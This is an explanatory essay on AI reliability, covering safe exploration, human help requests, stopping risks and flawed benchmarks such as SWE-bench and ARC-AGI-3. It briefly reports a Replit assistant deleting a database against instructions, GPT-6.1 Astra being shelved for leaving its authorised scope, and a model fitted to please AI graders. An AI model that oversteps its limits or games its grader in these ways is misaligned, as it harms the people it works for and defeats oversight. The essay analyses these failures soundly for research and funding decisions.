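Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut illustrates the problem with this assumption using an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a place where it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a place where it gets 0 forever. The agent can't tell the actions apart without trying one, and it can't undo its choice, so no algorithm can do better than guessing.

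Plaut and his coauthors proved that an agent with a knowledgeable mentor can learn in environments where mistakes may be permanent and nobody can reset the situation. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks the mentor what to do when its situation is too unlike those it has seen. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million.

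The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as they become less similar. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, and that the behaviour it has to learn comes from a family simple enough to learn from examples. The CoinRun results show how hard it is to measure similarity perfectly, since moving the coin changes the picture only slightly but changes the task a lot. The theorem also compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that performs as badly as a bad mentor could still satisfy it.

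In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor. Their agent has already learned a task and must choose whether to act or abstain on each new input. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can cause an unlimited loss. The agent sees the result only if it acts. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, that acting is beneficial in a fully familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

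That last assumption makes cautious experiments possible. If L is 2, acting at a distance of 3 from the familiar situation can lose at most 6 on average. The algorithm divides nearby situations into small regions, acts in each until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, and always abstains farther away. The longer the agent will operate, the farther out it experiments. Its average shortfall compared with the best possible choices approaches zero.

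Liaw and Plaut also proved that caution is necessary but not always enough. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is very unfamiliar, agents cannot safely learn whether acting would be good or disastrous, so they have to abstain and give up any benefit.

The guarantee is most useful for situations that a few numbers can describe. If each measurement is divided into ten ranges, three measurements give 1,000 regions and 20 give 10²⁰, far too many to try. The assumption that inputs are independent is also more realistic for a system that sorts loan applications than for a robot, whose actions determine what it sees next.

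### Who answers, and how quickly

A request for help makes a system safer only if somebody gives a good answer in time. Suppose an OOD detector catches 95% of dangerous situations, the person on duty recognises the danger in 80% of those, and the answer arrives in time in 90% of those. The system then handles 68% of dangerous situations correctly. Improving the detector to 100% would raise this only to 72%, while keeping the same detector and improving the person's recognition rate to 95% would raise it to 81%.

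Delay depends heavily on how busy the helpers are. In a standard queueing model, requests arrive at random and each takes a minute on average to answer. If there is one helper, who is busy half the time, a request waits an average of one minute before the helper gets to it. If the helper is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine minutes. A company that gives each helper as many agents as possible therefore makes requests wait much longer. A car at motorway speed, about 30 metres per second, travels 300 metres during even a ten-second wait.

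If 98 out of 100 alarms are false, the helper may begin to approve requests without looking closely. Supervisors can check for this by occasionally adding a known dangerous case to the queue and recording whether the helper catches it.

The person on duty may also lack the knowledge to answer. Dietterich cites research on organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. In a crisis, they give authority to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank. They also treat anomalies and near misses as signs of a fault in the system. Near misses can be hard to see in a robot's records. If a pedestrian jumps out of a self-driving car's way, the car may record that it kept the required two metres away and report no problem.

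Too much caution has costs of its own. Let p be the probability that an agent's action is wrong, h the harm if it is, g the share of errors the helper would catch, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile when

g × p × h > c.

If a wrong payment by a refund agent costs $200, and a check that catches 80% of errors costs $4, the agent should ask for a check when it has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Checking a payment with a 0.1% chance of error would cost $4 and save 16 cents on average. In a hospital, an urgent patient's X-ray could wait behind a hundred unnecessary referrals.

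### When stopping is dangerous

The formula for asking, like Liaw and Plaut's theorem, is misleading if it treats waiting as safe. The Waymo that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge contributed to a crash. A delivery drone has to keep flying or land, and landing may need the camera that has just stopped giving sensible results. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation leaves the patient with an open wound.

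Software agents can also cause harm by stopping halfway. An agent moving money between two accounts might withdraw it from the first and quit before paying it into the second. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the agent check for problems before the first step it can't undo, and by making the remaining steps succeed or fail together. Bonagiri and colleagues' tasks included an emergency dispatch system, but they scored safety by the risk of the actions an agent took, so an agent that quit before sending a needed ambulance could have received full marks.

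The safe alternative has to depend on the stage of the task. Suppose a car's camera becomes unreliable on a motorway, and the chance of a crash is 0.5% if it stops in its lane and 0.1% if it continues slowly to the next exit. It should continue, although on a quiet street stopping might be better. Someone also has to test the alternative in the conditions that trigger it. A pull-over manoeuvre that worked in every dry-weather test may fail in the snow that made the car attempt it.

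## Whether benchmark-driven progress delivers reliability

AI companies compete on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores on many of them have risen very fast. But a pull-over manoeuvre that fails in snow doesn't lower its developer's score on a benchmark without snow. If higher scores also bring fewer failures in unfamiliar situations, funders can largely leave reliability to that competition. Otherwise, research on reliability needs another way to show progress.

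### The case for shared tests

If two laboratories test their pneumonia detectors on their own data, both can claim to have the best one, and nobody else can tell who is right. Running both detectors on the same images quickly shows which performs better on them. The National Academies call the publication of data sets an important driver of progress in machine learning, and say that ImageNet spurred researchers to develop the deep learning methods that transformed computer vision.

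Shared tests also help researchers identify claims that don't hold up. Using one, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that specialised training methods had almost no advantage. Without a common test, funders might still be paying for methods whose apparent gains came from better tuning.

One test set can serve a great many models. If researchers fix k models before seeing any results, and test them all on the same n independent cases, then with 95% confidence every measured accuracy is within

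√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of the true one. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3 points for a million models. In practice, developers see their scores and adjust their models, which can break this guarantee. But Recht and colleagues found no sign that such tuning had spoiled ImageNet.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the case for benchmarks in his book "The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks". He argues that rankings of models are more dependable than their scores. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tested this in 2024 with "ImageNot", a collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it, with other categories and noisy pictures from the web. They took the main network designs that researchers had developed for ImageNet over the years and trained each on the new pictures. The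 designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence that the field learned something general about network design from ImageNet. But Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the networks on the new data, so the result helps an engineer decide which design to train for a new hospital. It doesn't show whether a detector already trained at Mount Sinai will work at that new hospital.

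### How scores rise for the wrong reasons

Reporting only the best of many versions inflates the score, just as it weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If 20 versions of a model would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the best score on a 500-question test will be about 74% on average. As an example of this practice, "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

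Training can also teach a model to satisfy whatever grades its work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgment. The feedback he includes from other users is mostly negative, but those users may not be typical.

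Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the accepted solution can pass a flawed test that rejects another model's correct solution.

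The way people choose questions can introduce errors too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its makers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

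Rejecting every question that models answer "correctly" raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If models get 90% of the 950 sound questions right, 95 of those remain. If no model gives the wrong official answer to any of the 50 faulty questions, all 50 remain, so 34% of the final test is faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

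Faulty benchmark tasks distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier check of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose, and their confidence matched their results much better.

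Careful benchmark makers can avoid many of these problems. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a private set of questions used to measure how much developers have fitted their models to the public ones. It also warns that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research independently.

A test with no mistakes in it can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "robustness" test might only check how a model handles typos. Such a test has poor construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. In "Measuring What Matters" (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest often couldn't tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

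In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined models' results on standard tests into a single measure of general ability, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked this measure, so a developer could present the effect of a larger model as progress on safety. It is good if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, but that improvement would have come without any safety research, so it doesn't show that funding such research helped.

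### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures reliability separately from average success. The researchers cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a company's working database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate would count that deletion the same as a badly formatted answer.

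The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. Each agent did every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words.

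Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

| Dimension | What the study measures | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and costs | Outcomes varied in all models, and the order of actions varied more than the kinds |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes to the surroundings and reworded instructions | Most models coped with the first two, but rewording still hurt many |
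| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA confidence separated successes from failures no better |
| Safety | How often agents broke a rule, and how serious it was | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

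Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score and report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the project's online summary, still gave this conclusion in late November 2026, but it covers the same 24 months as the paper, so it is weak evidence about the models released since.

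The overall score depends on accuracy more than it appears to. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. A model that improves from always failing to usually succeeding will therefore score as less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest this is because large models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that small models consistently fail more tasks.

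The predictability score has the opposite bias. It is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that has no idea which tasks it will fail, and always states its own success rate a as its confidence, scores 1 − a(1 − a), which rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%. In "Safetywashing", Ren, Basart and colleagues likewise found that Brier scores followed general ability much more closely than a measure of calibration alone did.

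The individual measures are more informative than the average. Rewording instructions shouldn't change what an agent does, but in many models it did. The result on confidence matters for any agent that is supposed to ask for help. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every GAIA task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check.

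The study doesn't show that agents are robust to unfamiliar tools. Most models scored near the maximum after the tool failures and format changes, but those changes may have been too mild. The study also ran the agents in only one way on each benchmark and used another language model to judge the rule-breaking. With only 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between models on those tasks could be due to chance.

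Still, the results show that reliability does not improve automatically along with accuracy. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers worked on them deliberately. If so, competition can improve reliability when developers measure it.

### Getting easy questions right every time

For years, many benchmarks counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in several tries. That makes sense in mathematics, where someone can check the proofs and keep the good one. A customer who asks for one refund gets one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. With five attempts, the difference is large:

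| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

Improving a model from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of its failures. This barely changes the middle column but raises the last column by 36 points.

Even a score for repeated success can have different explanations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt, and a company could catch most errors by running the model several times and comparing the answers. But the model might always answer the same 62.5%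 of the questions correctly and always give the same wrong answers to the rest, in which case repeating the questions would catch no errors. The company needs the results for each question to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

Google DeepMind released a benchmark on 24 November 2026 to test whether a model can answer elementary questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 questions, in text and pictures, covering 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

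Google says that leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the last six months. This supports the optimistic view, because many of those models came out before developers could have targeted the public exam. But Google develops models that such a test would rank, and LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that this is not an independent evaluation.

The exam's size limits how low a failure rate even a perfect score could establish. If the 544 questions were a random sample of everyday questions, answering them all without a failure would put an upper bound of about 0.55% on the failure rate, by the rule of three. The 20 abilities average about 27 questions each, so the upper bound for a single ability would be around 11%.

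The questions also won't stay a random sample. Google is holding a competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These would be useful for finding faults, but adding them will lower scores even if no model has become less reliable. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions that models fail also favours questions whose official answers are wrong, so someone should check the entries carefully.

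The exam covers ordinary tasks, so it mainly measures reliability in familiar conditions. That is still useful, because if a model reads the neon sign correctly on only four attempts out of five, we can't yet claim that it reads unfamiliar signs reliably.

### Five hundred vision models

Progress on one measure of reliability might bring progress on the others. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory tested this on more than 500 image classifiers, in work that CSET funded and summarised. The classifiers identified animal species, cancer in medical images, or land use in satellite pictures. The researchers scored each on five things:

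- accuracy on images like those in training
- accuracy on somewhat different images
- detection of images unlike anything in training
- calibration
- resistance to deliberately altered images

The researchers then varied the training data, network design and training procedure. Almost all the changes improved only one of the five scores. For example, adding edited copies of the training images raised accuracy on somewhat different images but had no clear effect on calibration or on the detection of very unfamiliar images. Methods for improving calibration generally improved nothing else.

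This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues' accuracy lines, which only relate one kind of accuracy to another. A detector can become more accurate in two hospitals at once without getting better at recognising a disease it has never seen.

The result is partly encouraging because developers could apply several changes to improve each score in turn without lowering the others. But it also suggests that a property nobody measures may not improve at all. A funder who rewards only three of the five scores should expect little progress on the other two.

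Pre-training was the main exception, raising a combined reliability score by more than 10%, mostly through better robustness. Pre-training on pictures together with text worked best, but it also slightly reduced accuracy on images like those in training. A developer who looked only at that accuracy could have rejected the most useful change in the study.

The finding is consistent with the evidence on CLIP in the section on training. It also strengthens the case for benchmark-driven progress, because competition for higher scores led to much of today's large-scale pre-training. But the finding covers only image classifiers with fixed answers, and CSET says it is unclear which kinds of failure broader pre-training can fix.

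### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest evidence for a sceptic to explain comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in early September with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

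The harness had already made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes applying the same two features to that model. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. The low official scores therefore partly reflected what the model could remember. Even so, a threefold increase is far too small to explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

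Smaller settings also affect scores. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning effort set to "low" and 35.2% with it set to "none". Anyone quoting a score for Astra should give the settings, as Majumdar's definition of a task requires.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That is a reasonable objection to using the higher score, 99.9%, to compare companies. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, because the second harness helps a model remember its own work and, as ARC Prize describes it, doesn't explain the games. The Standard result was also achieved without such help.

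A benchmark result is more informative when it can be compared with a prediction made before the test. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve, and had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The expectation was wrong, because once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people.

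So benchmark-driven progress can deliver a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, at least in games like these. Someone who said in March that current methods could not do this was wrong. But several features of the games make them easier than the situations where reliability matters most.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is openly unfamiliar, so a player knows from the first move that it has to explore. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a system notices an unannounced change, such as when a pneumonia detector encounters a new disease or a company changes its payment rules without updating its refund agent. Exploring in the games is also safe, because a bad move only loses points. In Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" example, the first bad move is final, so learning quickly from mistakes doesn't help.

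The games also always respond to a move in the same way, and their goals are fixed. ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. After March, developers knew what kind of game to expect, much as the teams in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme knew the types of novelty. A score from September is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the same score would have been on launch day, although nothing shows that OpenAI trained Astra specifically for such games.

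Learning new rules quickly also doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. Later in September, news agencies reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra is a different model, and its test results aren't public, so we can't compare the two abilities in detail. But for an agent with access to a payment system, staying within scope is at least as important as learning new rules quickly.

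Researchers could adapt the games to test more of what reliability requires. After a model has learned a game, they could change one rule without warning, make one move end the game permanently, and let the model pause to ask a question. They would record how often the model noticed the change before making the fatal move. They should also run games with no change, to see how often it asks a question unnecessarily.

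### What a score can answer

The question is usually which benchmarks to use, rather than whether to use any. The National Academies criticise machine learning for focusing on accuracy, but they also complain that very few public data sets exist for safety-critical work. They want benchmarks for ordinary prediction, learning by trial and error, modelling a system's users, detecting novelty, and recognising when a system has left its intended conditions. They also want researchers to study how much a system sacrifices one quality for another, such as accuracy for speed or security.

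Rabanser and colleagues suggest benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, for instance by renaming database fields or adding tool failures at a realistic rate. They also want researchers to repeat the tests over time, because the world changes even if the agent doesn't. Newly generated tasks would be harder to memorise, though developers could still learn the kinds of change the generator makes. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can game reliability scores too.

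Even with better benchmarks, a score alone would not show how reliable a model is in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on older work in software engineering to argue that people should assess reliability for particular users and conditions. He notes that testing on cases representative of normal use may find fewer unknown faults than searching for difficult cases, while giving better evidence of reliability for that use. He proposes questions and possible methods, but not a tested procedure. The distinction between finding faults and measuring reliability is still useful for funders, because researchers may promise to find faults and then report the results as a failure rate.

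| Question | Can a benchmark score answer it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems does better on these tasks? | Yes | Enough tasks, and equal settings |
| Which design should we train on new data? | Often, as ImageNot suggests | A small trial on the new data |
| How often will the system fail for our customers? | Only if the tasks are a fair sample of their use | Records of use, and a limit on how far it may change |
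| Did a safety method work? | Only partly | A comparison with equally capable systems that didn't use it |
| Will it work when conditions change in a way the test didn't include? | No | An explanation of its behaviour, tested with predictions made beforehand |

An explanation belongs in the last row when it predicts what would happen if something changed. For example, "the detector relies on the lungs" implies that the detector's answers will stay the same when someone replaces the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A high score on ordinary images does not imply this.

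Predictions of when a system will fail also need scoring, so research on them can have its own benchmarks, such as the AIMO Interpretability Challenge. The important distinction is whether a benchmark measures the system's success or the researchers' ability to predict its failures.

### Judging a proposal

Suppose a team applies for a grant to develop a new way of training pneumonia detectors. It has already raised accuracy from 80% to 84% on a benchmark of 2,000 images from five hospitals, and it wants funding to reach 88%. The team says the new training stops detectors from relying on the metal tokens, and that the detectors will therefore be reliable at other hospitals.

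The benchmark result supports only part of this claim. Even if we treat the two scores as independent, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The new detector seems to be better on images from these five hospitals. But the result doesn't show whether the tokens contributed to the improvement, and raising the score to 88% wouldn't show that either.

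The funder could ask the team to test its explanation directly. The team would take 1,000 images, replace each token with one from another hospital and leave the rest of the image alone. It would first record its prediction that the old detector will change its answer on at least 10% of the images and the new one on at most 1%. If both detectors change fewer than 1% of their answers, the tokens didn't cause the difference. The new method would still have the better score, but the team would need another explanation for it, such as longer training.

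If the explanation passes, it should also predict something about new hospitals. The funder could choose ten at random and give the team their X-rays without diagnoses. The team would use only the tokens to name the three hospitals where the new detector will have the largest advantage over the old one. There are 120 ways to choose three hospitals from ten, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. A radiologist would then read 100 images from each hospital. Each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can work only if the team expects large differences, of perhaps 15 points.

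The funder should also ask what the team would conclude if the score reached 88% and these predictions failed. "The method improves accuracy on the benchmark, but we don't know why" is a good answer, and might still justify a smaller grant. If the team would still claim that the method is reliable at other hospitals, the proposed experiments don't test its main claim.

Correct predictions would make the explanation much more credible but would not show how many hospitals can safely use the detector. If the new detector met the required accuracy at all ten, the share of hospitals where it falls short could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. A buyer who needs that share to be below 5% would have to pay for a test at 59 hospitals, which the funder could make a second stage of the grant.
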